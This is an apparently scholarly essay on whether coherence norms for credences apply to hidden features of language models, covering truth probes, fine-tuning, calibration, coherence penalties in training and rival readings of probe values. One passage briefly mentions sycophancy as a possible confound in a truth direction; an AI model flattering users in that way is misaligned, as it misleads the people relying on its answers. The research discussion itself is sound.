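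So a truth standard for answers applies to a feature only if the feature contributes to true answers by representing what is true. One way to look for such a contribution is to check how fine-tuning changes a model's truth directions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions. To find a truth direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions before and after fine-tuning were very similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the pre-trained version also worked on the fine-tuned one. Its accuracy was within four percentage points of a probe trained on the fine-tuned version itself, on all six datasets.

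Fine-tuning can change a direction when necessary. In a test, adding the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the pre-trained version's direction made it refuse only eight. By contrast, Du and colleagues conclude that models develop their internal representation of truthfulness mostly in pre-training and keep it afterwards.

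The best candidate for a feature that has truth as its standard was there before anyone rewarded truthful answers. This is a difficulty for the view that features acquire that standard through fine-tuning, but it doesn't refute it. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and they now have a function in flight. Fine-tuning might likewise preserve an old direction because the direction now contributes to truthful answers. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same model with rewards unrelated to truth, such as rewards for brevity. If the direction survived equally well, its contribution to truthful answers wouldn't be what preserved it.

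Interventions give more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Du and colleagues had models label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", and could often reverse the label by pushing the hidden state along the truth direction. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the opposite label, the average effect in the fine-tuned Llama model was between 0.71 and 0.88 on five datasets and 0.62 on the sixth. The direction clearly affects the model's answers when the task is to label statements.

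Ying and colleagues tested a Llama model on 1,024 factual questions that called for an answer instead of a label. They measured its preference for the correct answer over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, as a difference in log-probabilities. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased this preference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the direction that worked for every kind reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues think the general direction may mix information about facts with information about sycophancy. But the results suggest that the feature that looks most like a general representation of truth may contribute nothing to true answers. If so, holding the model's answers to a standard gives us no reason to hold that feature to the same standard.

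### Can success take the place of an aim?

Herrmann and Levinstein's argument doesn't require training to reward truth. They think it is a mistake to infer from a system's training goal how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things. A language model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text or please users.

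Their reason for attributing beliefs to a model is that beliefs would help explain why it performs so well. True beliefs can explain skilful performance, so a belief-like feature should be accurate on subjects the model ought to know about. Probability theory is part of the best available account of rational degrees of belief, so the feature should also be roughly coherent. They also favour coherence because a measurement of belief should give the same result when the wording changes, and because coherent readings let us interpret the model as having a single view of the world.

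Wilder takes a similar view of behaviour in a post on the psychology of language models. Any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent, so attributing beliefs explains nothing unless we also assume some standard of rationality. Wilder mentions Savage's theorem, which shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. We can call those probabilities its beliefs.

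Joyce argues that an incoherent credence is defective. Herrmann and Levinstein instead use coherence to help judge whether a feature counts as a credence at all, so an incoherent feature is a poor candidate for one but may have nothing wrong with it. Their argument also takes its account of rational belief partly from the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, so it can't independently support applying those arguments to a network.

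The accuracy argument could still give us a reason to expect coherence, if a network's success requires it. If a feature's readings for a statement and its negation are each within 0.05 of the truth values, they must sum to between 0.9 and 1.1, so a feature that is this accurate on well-known facts can't be badly incoherent about them. When the evidence is mixed, accuracy requires much less coherence. Moving from readings of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the Brier score by only 0.02, and a network could perform very well without ever making that improvement.

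The evidence suggests that models can do well with a fair amount of incoherence. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return experiment, models that differed greatly in coherence had similar Brier scores. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms.

Those results concern stated probabilities. For internal states, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Vafa and others of networks trained on games, navigation and logic puzzles. The networks did well on existing tests, but their internal models varied in coherence. Another study they cite suggests that a network trained on Othello produces its moves partly by using many separate rules of thumb. Such rules can produce good predictions even if no single internal state assigns coherent probabilities.

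More coherent models tended to forecast better in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, and Smolin and Wilder found that the idea of a belief was most useful for predicting the most capable models. Coherence may therefore increase with ability. If so, it would be reasonable to expect a very capable model to be coherent, but that wouldn't show that its success depends on coherence, since larger models with better training could become more coherent and more capable for separate reasons.

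### When incoherence lowers the training loss

Whether incoherence harms a network depends on how the rest of the network uses the feature. For example, a model might have to complete two sentences from a weather column, "Rain tomorrow is ..." and "A dry day tomorrow is ...". The columnist is cautious and writes "possible" both times. A probe on the model's hidden states reads 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for a dry day. The later layers give "possible" a probability of 0.9 if the hidden state lies above the point where the probe reads 0.55, and 0.2 otherwise.

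Now move both hidden states to the point where the probe reads 0.5. The readings become coherent, and their Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains. But the model now gives "possible" a probability of 0.2 in each sentence. The training loss for a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the total loss for the two words rises:

before: −log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0.21

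after: −log 0.2 − log 0.2 = 3.22.

The training loss depends on what the columnist wrote, not on the weather, so changing the feature's readings to 0.5 and 0.5 raises the loss in both worlds, even though these coherent readings dominate the incoherent ones by the Brier score. Anyone who says the feature ought to change in this way is applying a standard that was not used to train it.

Further training could lower the threshold to 0.45, and the model would then do as well with the coherent readings as it did before. But this change would not reduce the training loss, so the loss doesn't favor it.

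The training loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. But it scores the model's next-token probabilities, which always sum to 1, not the readings of a probe on an earlier layer.

The example does depend on the later layers using only one threshold. Suppose instead that they use the reading for many decisions whose costs differ. Let x be the reading for a sentence and t the threshold for a particular decision, so that the network acts if x is at least t. Acting on a false sentence costs t, and failing to act on a true one costs 1 − t. If the sentence is true, the network pays 1 − t for every threshold above x. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost is

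∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2.

If the sentence is false, the network loses t for every threshold t up to x, an average loss of x²/2. This is half the Brier score, as is the average loss when the sentence is true. Readings of 0.6 and 0.6 give an average loss of 0.26 in either kind of weather, while readings of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. For a feature that serves this wide a range of decisions, incoherence would therefore increase the loss in every world. An uneven spread of thresholds would give a different score, but it would still be strictly proper as long as the thresholds cover the whole scale.

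This is the best case for applying the accuracy argument to a hidden feature, and it doesn't require the feature to aim at anything. It does require that the later layers set each threshold at the point on the probe's scale that the losses require, and that the losses depend on whether sentences are true. The weather example meets neither condition. Researchers would have to show that a real feature meets both, and the accuracy of a probe's readings isn't enough to show that.

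Hofweber and colleagues describe a related difficulty for fine-tuned models, which may have to be truthful and also reproduce the patterns of contradictory text. If such a model has inconsistent beliefs, the cause may be a failure to be truthful or success in reproducing the text. They propose to distinguish these explanations by training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

### People who rely on probe readings

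None of these difficulties affects a person who uses a probe's readings as their own credences. Suppose a journalist wants to know which of three candidates won an election years ago, and a probe reads 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three. Exactly one of them won, so the readings should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives about 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, which improves the Brier score by about 0.013 whoever won. Because the journalist wants accurate credences, the accuracy argument applies whether or not the network's features aim at the truth.

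The benefit is small because the correction adds no information about the election. It is also an improvement in the Brier score, which may make no difference to someone with only one decision to make. For example, a journalist who will name a winner only if a reading exceeds 0.8 will name nobody, with or without the correction.

As with the coin whose chance of heads was known, the evidence can favour coherent numbers that don't dominate the original ones. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "the mayor resigned" and 0.4 for "the mayor did not resign", and earlier tests showed that it is reliable on plain sentences but close to guessing on sentences with "not". A journalist who trusts the tests should keep the 0.9 and change the 0.4 to 0.1, even though this could worsen the Brier score and moving to 0.75 and 0.25 is guaranteed to improve it.

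## Does training a network to predict text make its internals coherent?

Training might make a network's hidden features coherent even if no norm of coherence applies to them. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a purely pre-trained model should be judged against its text and not against the truth, but that leaves open what training does to those states. The accuracy argument suggests one way training could make them coherent. Pre-training lowers the logarithmic loss, which is a strictly proper scoring rule, so if a network is incoherent, further training might lower its loss by making it coherent. Whether it would do so depends on which numbers the loss is applied to.

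### What the training loss guarantees

Suppose that "The museum is" continues with "open" 70 per cent of the time and "closed" 30 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, a model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.639. In general, if q(w) is the true frequency of each word and p(w) is the model's probability for it, the average loss exceeds its minimum by

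Σ q(w) log(q(w) / p(w)),

which is zero only when p and q are the same. A model that reaches the minimum gives every token its true frequency in that context.

The next-token probabilities are coherent even before training. The model always rescales its scores to sum to 1, so even with random weights, its probabilities satisfy the probability axioms for propositions such as "the next word is 'open'". Training makes these probabilities more accurate.

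Multiplying the model's next-word probabilities gives probabilities for whole passages. If the model assigns "open" a probability of 0.7, and assigns "today" 0.4 after "open", then "open today" has a probability of 0.28. That leaves 0.42 for all the other continuations that begin with "open". If these probabilities were used as prices for bets on how the text continues, nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

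However, the guarantee covers only propositions about text, not propositions about what the text describes, such as whether a museum is open. After "Is the museum open?", a model might give "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. After "Is the museum closed?", it might give "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Each pair sums to 1, but the two probabilities of "yes" sum to 1.3. Neither the rescaling nor the multiplication constrains this sum, because the two probabilities are for continuations of different texts.

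Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove a related result by treating the probability of a sentence as the model's degree of belief in what the sentence states. Under this interpretation, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1 whenever any other string has nonzero probability. Every logical truth of the form "not both Q and not-Q" should have probability 1, but a distribution over separate strings can give probability 1 to only one of them. Asher and Bhar conclude that such a model must make logical errors and would also place bad bets.

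The proof is a good reason not to read string probabilities as credences. It is weaker evidence that a model's credences are incoherent, because the proposal to divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent already excludes the probability that goes to other strings. Asher and Bhar fix the problem by computing the probability of a negated statement as one minus the probability of the original statement, which makes the numbers coherent regardless of what the network has learned.

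A model's probabilities can drift when it answers the same question more than once, even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 0.6. The second time, it gives B 0.8 if it has just answered B and 0.45 if it has just answered something else. The average for the second answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66. This is coherent as a distribution over pairs of answers. But the model's own answer contains no new information about the question, so if both numbers are credences in B, the expected rise from 0.6 to 0.66 is an error. *From Drift to Coherence* reports this kind of drift on multiple-choice questions. It faded after enough repetitions, and an extra term in the fine-tuning loss reduced it from the start.

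### Two consistent authors and one inconsistent predictor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that even a perfect predictor can have such faults. The paper is a single-author preprint with no external peer review, but the proof is only a few lines long and easy to check.

Suppose two authors write equally often about whether Homer was one person. The first always says so and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 80 per cent of the time and casually 20 per cent of the time, and the second does the reverse. The style correlation, which Dragonevskiy calls ρ, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a formal passage comes from the first author is

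(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The ideal predictor therefore gives "Homer was one person" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A trader using formal language sells the predictor a ticket for 80 cents that pays one dollar if the proposition is true. The trader then switches to casual language and buys an identical ticket back for 20 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps 60 cents whether or not the proposition is true. With one ticket traded each way, the sure profit equals ρ. Per dollar of total stake, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar used, the profit is half that, or 30 cents here.

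The predictor is coherent within each style. Its formal probabilities are 0.8 for the proposition and 0.2 for the negation, so a researcher who asked only formal questions would find nothing wrong. A larger model or more text would not make the probabilities agree across styles, because this predictor already matches its text exactly. If it gave 0.5 in both styles, its average loss on these assertions would rise from 0.500 to 0.693, so minimizing the training loss works against coherence here.

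The same arithmetic can produce incoherence about negations. Suppose the first author writes 80 per cent of the pages headed "Was Homer one person?" and the second writes 80 per cent of the pages headed "Was Homer several people?" The ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after each heading, so the probabilities sum to 1.6 rather than 1, even though neither author contradicts himself.

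One obvious objection is that style is evidence about the author. A doctor who gives flu a probability of 0.8 for a patient with a fever and 0.2 for one without isn't incoherent, because the two numbers rest on different evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this about the corpus, but replies that users choose how to phrase a question, so the phrasing carries no evidence about Homer once people are using the model. A trader who asks in both styles profits whatever the reason for the prices. Dragonevskiy describes the defect as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, not as a mistake in Bayesian reasoning.

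The reply gives anyone who sells the model's answers a reason to fix them, but the objection still holds as a claim about the network's internals. The ideal predictor is fully coherent about who is writing, and its 0.8 is an excellent estimate of that. The number is wrong only if someone interprets it as a credence about Homer.

Real networks seem to reproduce mixtures like this one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the two solutions' combined probability. Much of the shortfall from 50 came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the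 errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the combined probability of that solution and all the errors that could have occurred. Training thus did little to remove a self-consistent error, although one false rule of a different design, which corrupted only a single step, lost some probability to the correct solution.

### When researchers write the text

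A researcher who writes the whole training corpus knows which sentences follow from which. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of 204 million tokens about an invented world, starting from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, an open database. It contained plain statements, such as where someone studied, along with sentences labelled true or false and sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this corpus, and the network memorised over 90 per cent of the facts.

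Its probabilities were still incoherent. The probabilities of "true" after a statement and after its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. The probability the network gave a fact as the continuation of a sentence differed by 0.40 on average from its probability that the same sentence was true. Hase and colleagues also report errors of 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or", but these are harder to interpret because their formula for "A and B" multiplies the probabilities of A and B, which assumes independence. This is reasonable for sentences paired at random, but the axioms don't require it.

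The negation result also has two possible explanations. Hase and colleagues think the network never learned what the logical words mean. But they made the labels on plain sentences noisy and kept the labels on negated sentences correct. A perfect predictor of this text might give "true" a probability of 0.7 after a fact and almost 0 after its negation, so the two would sum to about 0.7 instead of 1. Some of the measured incoherence may therefore come from predicting the corpus accurately.

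Hase and colleagues trained a network further on new facts, one at a time, for 40 steps each. The network learned every new sentence. Some of the new facts should have changed the answer to a related question. For example, a new place of study may change a person's most likely occupation. The network got only 1 per cent of these related answers right. The average gap between stating a fact and labelling it true grew from 0.40 to 0.52.

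*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson 2023) used a much simpler language, in which each sentence only places one of 200 objects before or after another. Betz and Richardson hid the word for "before" or "after" and treated the network's probability for it as a degree of belief. Networks pre-trained on consistent texts had incoherent degrees of belief, which gradually became more coherent as the networks trained on texts they had generated themselves. So training on text can increase coherence, but in this experiment the gain came from text that expressed the network's provisional beliefs.

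Earlier experiments in the same language suggest where the initial incoherence comes from. According to *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, the strength of a network's belief in a sentence follows the share of authors who assert it. If every author takes a position on every sentence, these shares are averages of consistent opinions and must be coherent. The three raters who approved A, approved B and rejected "A and B" by majority vote had shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which obey the axioms. The contradiction appears only when the vote rounds these shares to yes or no. But real authors leave most consequences of their views unwritten, so the shares for different sentences come from different groups of people and need not be coherent. The networks were less coherent when the texts left such gaps, and also when the corpus was more diverse.

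### Where training does produce calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that pre-trained models are often calibrated about the meanings of their answers, although the training loss scores only tokens. They had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the proportion of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

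Nakkiran and colleagues begin their explanation by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence in the largest group can lower its loss. Suppose that on some questions the model gives its largest group of answers a total probability of 70 per cent, but that group is right only 60 per cent of the time. Scaling down the probability of every answer in the group until the total is 60 per cent, and scaling up the rest, would lower the average loss on those questions by 0.023.

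The step from the theorem to real models is a conjecture, which assumes that pre-training finds any improvement the network could easily learn. This improvement isn't always easy to learn, because the network writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for the first token according to what the whole answer will probably mean. So calibration should arise when the network can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts writing, and should fail when the answer depends on a long calculation.

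The results of more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were mostly consistent with this. Nearly all pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the small ones. When the same models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Fine-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family of three models, the pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on sample answers were better calibrated than a version trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer from each pair of answers. This method doesn't use a proper scoring rule, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to produce calibrated models.

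Token probabilities don't guarantee that a model is calibrated about meanings, and even a model that is can be incoherent. For example, a model might be asked about 100 football matches, of which the home team won 60. When asked whether the home team won, it gives a probability of 0.6 for every match. When asked whether the home team failed to win, it gives 0.2 for 50 matches, 10 of which the team failed to win, and 0.6 for the other 50, 30 of which the team failed to win. The model is perfectly calibrated on both questions. But coherence requires the two probabilities for each match to sum to 1, and they sum to 0.8 for half the matches and 1.2 for the rest.

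### Adding coherence to the loss

If training on prediction doesn't make a model's answers to differently worded questions consistent, developers can add a term to the loss that does. Dragonevskiy first measured incoherence in four existing fine-tuned models, three Qwen2.5 and one SmolLM3. He built 600 small sets of related propositions, some about real places and people and some about fictional ones. He asked each question in three formats, one in English and two in Russian, with and without an irrelevant preamble. He took the first token of the answer as the credence.

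He had written down in advance that he would drop the project if the median guaranteed profit stayed below 0.05 per unit of stake for every model, and it did. He then broke the results down and found much more incoherence between formats than within them.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between two formats | Propositions with profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
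| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the prices for the same proposition in the two formats differed by more than 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model was incoherent mainly when comparing mountains by height and rivers by length, while its answers about capital cities were almost perfectly coherent.

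We would expect this pattern from the theorem about the two authors, but it supports the theorem only weakly. Dragonevskiy says he found the pattern after the fact. The theorem describes a perfect pre-trained predictor, whereas these models are small and fine-tuned. The comparison also leaves out the third format, which gave unreliable answers. The remaining two formats differ in language, so part of the gap could arise because the models are weaker in Russian.

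Some of the apparent coherence behind the tiny medians within a format is only extreme confidence. Dragonevskiy later scored how far each answer was from 0.5, on a scale where a credence of 0.5 gets 0, 0.9 gets about 0.53 and certainty gets 1. The 7-billion model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. A model that assigns 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation passes the test without having any graded estimates. SmolLM3 did not follow this pattern, and was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

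The training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran each of two treatments four times. The control runs trained the model only to answer factual questions correctly. The other runs added a penalty equal to the profit the best possible trader could make by betting on a statement against its negation or on one format against another. The median profit on negations was 0.237 before training. It rose to 0.331 in the control runs and fell to 0.003 in the runs with the penalty.

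But two of the four runs with the trader collapsed, and the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that the credences could all move to 0.5, or could become extreme and agree with one another while no longer matching the facts. Both outcomes avoid the penalty because the trader detects only disagreement between credences. The collapse did not show up in the coherence score. In the run he singles out as the success, the trader's median profit was 0.006, which is worse than the average for all four.

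He next added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known and lowered the weight of the trader's term. Across ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, against 0.282 in the control runs. The profit between formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and accuracy on facts was 0.848, slightly above the control's 0.832. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Four more runs at the original weight also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the Brier term prevented it, rather than the lower weight. But the new experiment also kept the best saved version from each run instead of the last one, which may explain part of the improvement.

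A further test separated the two penalties. The Brier term, which rewards true answers, cut the profit on negations to 0.118 when used alone but left the profit between formats at 0.137, no better than the control. Only the trader's term made the two formats agree. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where it largely carried over to a wording of negation not used in training. One of four runs at 7 billion parameters collapsed, but a small follow-up with different weights avoided this. Dragonevskiy set his thresholds before each registered experiment but kept the records himself, so nobody outside can confirm the dates.

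### How far does the pressure reach inside the network?

All these penalties act on answers. They do reach one feature of the hidden states directly. Let h be the final hidden state, and let w_yes and w_no be the output weights that turn h into scores for "yes" and "no". The share of "yes" among the two is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_yes − w_no)·h)).

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe with weights w_yes − w_no. If training makes a model's yes-or-no answers coherent, this probe's readings at the last layer will be coherent too. But the probe only reads off the answer the model is about to give, so a researcher could learn as much by asking the model.

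No such identity holds for earlier layers. A network could compute an incoherent feature in its middle layers and correct the answer in its last few, and the trader's profit would still be zero. Dragonevskiy measured only answers, so his results don't show whether training made the middle layers coherent or only corrected the answer later. One could find out by fixing a probe on a middle layer before training and reading it again afterwards.

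Training a network to predict tokens shapes its hidden states, and in artificial settings it produces something very like a set of credences. Suppose a machine moves at random among a few hidden conditions and emits tokens. To predict the next token as well as possible, a network needs the probability of each condition given the tokens so far. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found these probabilities as linear functions of the hidden states in trained transformers and other networks. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two machines that influence each other. After 50,000 training steps, a linear probe recovered the correct probabilities for both with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

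The close fit is the best evidence that training on text can give a network coherent internals. The fact that the readings sum to 1 isn't evidence of this, because a linear probe fitted by least squares, with a constant term, to targets that always sum to 1 will give readings that sum to 1 on any input, even if the hidden states are noise.

Researchers often call such a state a "belief state", though the name suggests more than the definition requires. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any summary of the earlier tokens that keeps everything useful for predicting the later ones. Cubing every number in such a summary loses no information, so the result is still a belief state, even though its numbers may no longer sum to 1. The definition also covers only the prediction of tokens, not whatever the tokens are about.

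In the Homer example, the hidden condition that helps predict the text is which author is writing. A network could hold a coherent probability for each author and predict the text perfectly without having any credence about Homer. If researchers probed it only with formal sentences, they would find 0.8 for "Homer was one person" and 0.2 for its negation, and might well report a coherent belief about Homer. The calibrated models may contain something similar. In Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, the network has to predict what its own answer will mean, so the probability is about its output.

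Training can also produce features that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this can happen in a one-layer transformer. In its training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false. This lowered its loss on later tokens, because a false statement is a sign that more will follow. The direction could therefore measure how reliable the current text is, and nothing in this mechanism requires its values to obey the probability axioms.

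A coherence test is less informative the more directly training rewards coherence. If a trader's penalty led other features to pass the test as often as credences do, passing would not change the odds that a feature is a credence.

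## If a feature is coherent, is it a credence or some other probability-like quantity?

If a farm is 50 per cent wheat, 30 per cent barley and 20 per cent pasture, these shares satisfy the probability axioms. No share is negative, the whole farm's share is 1, and the share for "wheat or barley" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Yet the shares measure land area rather than degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists normalised mass, length, area and volume among the quantities that satisfy the axioms but have nothing to do with probability.

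Frequencies and physical chances also obey the probability axioms, though neither is a degree of belief. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the frequencies of rain and no rain are 0.3 and 0.7. An atom with a half-life of one hour has a 0.5 chance of decaying within the hour, even if nobody has ever thought about atoms. A researcher who finds coherent readings has therefore found something that adds up like a probability, which may or may not be a degree of belief. Checking more consequences of the axioms can't settle which it is, because anything that obeys the axioms obeys all their consequences.

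### Reasons to require coherence that use neither argument

Neither the Dutch book argument nor the accuracy argument applies to a hidden feature without further assumptions, but there are other reasons to want belief-like features to be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason based on measurement. A probe that measures how strongly a model believes "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should give the same number for "Proust was French and Paris is in France." If the probe shows that the model strongly believes Paris is in France, we should also be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France.

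Any measurement should give the same reading for rewordings of a statement, so this requirement doesn't single out credences. It excludes features that track wording, such as sentence length, but not those that track some other property of what the sentence describes. It is also weaker than the probability axioms, since stretching a probe's scale can stop the readings for a statement and its negation from summing to 1 without giving any two rewordings different readings.

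Herrmann and Levinstein also want to be able to understand a model as having roughly one view of the world. If a probe gave very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we couldn't say what the model believed. Coherent readings give us one view, in the sense of a single weighting of the possible cases. But it may not be the model's view of the actual world, since a picture of a fictional world can also be consistent.

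The most ambitious reason comes from the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how we could work out what a stranger believes without already knowing their language. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, both treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. Suppose we translate a stranger's word as "cow", and the stranger then seems to say that cows lay eggs, live under the sea and have no bodies. We would conclude that we had mistranslated the word, not that the stranger had odd beliefs about cows.

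If Davidson and Lewis are right, a feature's readings aren't beliefs if they are wildly incoherent, but coherent readings aren't necessarily beliefs either. Besides coherence, Davidson's interpreter assumes from the start that a stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and uses those matters to connect the stranger's words to the world. Coherence among a feature's readings doesn't establish such a connection, so somebody has to check the readings against something else.

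### Is coherence a norm or part of the definition?

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence as a share of assent. They call the requirement that assent to not-p should match dissent from p "at best a norm of rationality". A model that violates this requirement still has credences, but they are incoherent, which counts against the model's rationality rather than the definition.

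People seem to have credences even when those credences are incoherent. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, imagine a conversation in 2018 about NASA's Perseverance rover. One friend is 40 per cent confident that the rover will launch and 60 per cent confident that it will land successfully on Mars. Since it can't land without launching, he has made a mistake. We can only describe the mistake by stating his credences. If credences were coherent by definition, he would have none in these propositions, and we couldn't criticise them as incoherent.

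Davidson's view survives this example because he requires beliefs to be only largely coherent. On his view, a person can have some incoherent beliefs, but states that are nearly all incoherent with one another are not beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, who treat coherence as a matter of degree, take the same position about networks.

The disagreement matters most when a feature fails a coherence test. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the feature might be an irrational credence, and we can still identify the model's credences by its answers. A researcher who studies hidden states because the answers may be lies can't use that method, and so is more tempted to use coherence to identify credences.

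### Which other quantities obey the axioms?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence can't identify beliefs because too many other things satisfy it. Their examples are truth in some other possible world, what most Westerners believe, and being both true and easy to verify. They expect many such rivals to remain even if researchers test a wider range of sentences. Checking each candidate supports this expectation, although the full axioms exclude two of their three examples.

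| What the feature might track | Do a sentence and its negation sum to 1? | Do conjunctions obey the axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in another possible world | Yes | Yes |
| Average credence of a coherent population | Yes | Yes |
| Credence of one coherent character | Yes | Yes |
| What the majority believes | Only if nearly everyone has an opinion | Not always |
| Being true and easily verified | Not for claims that are hard to check | Usually |
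| Share of texts asserting a claim, among those that assert or deny it | Yes | Not always |
| Probability of the model's answer | Not always, if the questions are separate | Not always |
| Probability of a hidden condition of the text's source | Yes | Yes, for claims about the source |

Suppose we assign 1 to every sentence that is true in a world where Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, and 0 to every sentence that is false there. These numbers obey the probability axioms because that world contains no contradictions. A model writing a novel about Napoleon's victory might well have a feature whose readings match these numbers. The readings would be wrong about Waterloo but right about chemistry, which is the same in both worlds, so a researcher who tested the feature only on chemistry would find it both coherent and accurate.

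An average of coherent credences is always coherent, for the same reason that any mixture of coherent credences is. Other ways of summarising a population's opinions don't have this property. Suppose three people have these credences about a race that exactly one of three horses will win:

| | Horse A | Horse B | Horse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
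| Third person | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The means sum to 1, but the medians sum to 0.9. A test that only compared sentences with their negations would miss this, because the median credence that horse A loses is 0.7. Similarly, the three raters who by majority accepted A, accepted B and rejected "A and B" give majority-belief readings of 1, 1 and 0. These readings pass every test on negations but fail on the conjunction, which must have a reading of 1 if A and B both do. If many people have no opinion, majority belief fails on negations as well. For example, most people believe neither that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even nor that it is odd.

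The same example rules out "true and easily verified". The number of stars is either even or not, but nobody can easily check which, so both sentences get 0. The numbers for "true and easily verified" and "false or not easily verified" do sum to 1, but for the negated sentence a probe returns the number for "the negation is true and easily verified" instead. This alternative passes the coherence test only on datasets of well-known facts, where everything true is also easy to check. Researchers have to use those datasets when they need labels, but a coherence test needs no labels, so it can include claims about the number of stars.

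The share of texts discussing a claim that assert it is usually incoherent for conjunctions, because different texts discuss different claims. Suppose 90 of the 100 articles on whether a drug lowers blood pressure say that it does, and 90 of the 100 on whether it causes headaches say that it does. Only ten articles discuss whether it does both, and two of them say that it does. The shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, but coherence requires at least 0.8 for the conjunction.

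### The beliefs of a character

A model writing dialogue for a doctor in 1850 has to track what the doctor believes. A feature that does this might assign 0.1 to "Mosquitoes spread malaria" and 0.9 to its negation. If the doctor's beliefs are coherent, the feature's values will be coherent across every combination of sentences, but they will be a poor guide to the model's answers to a modern patient.

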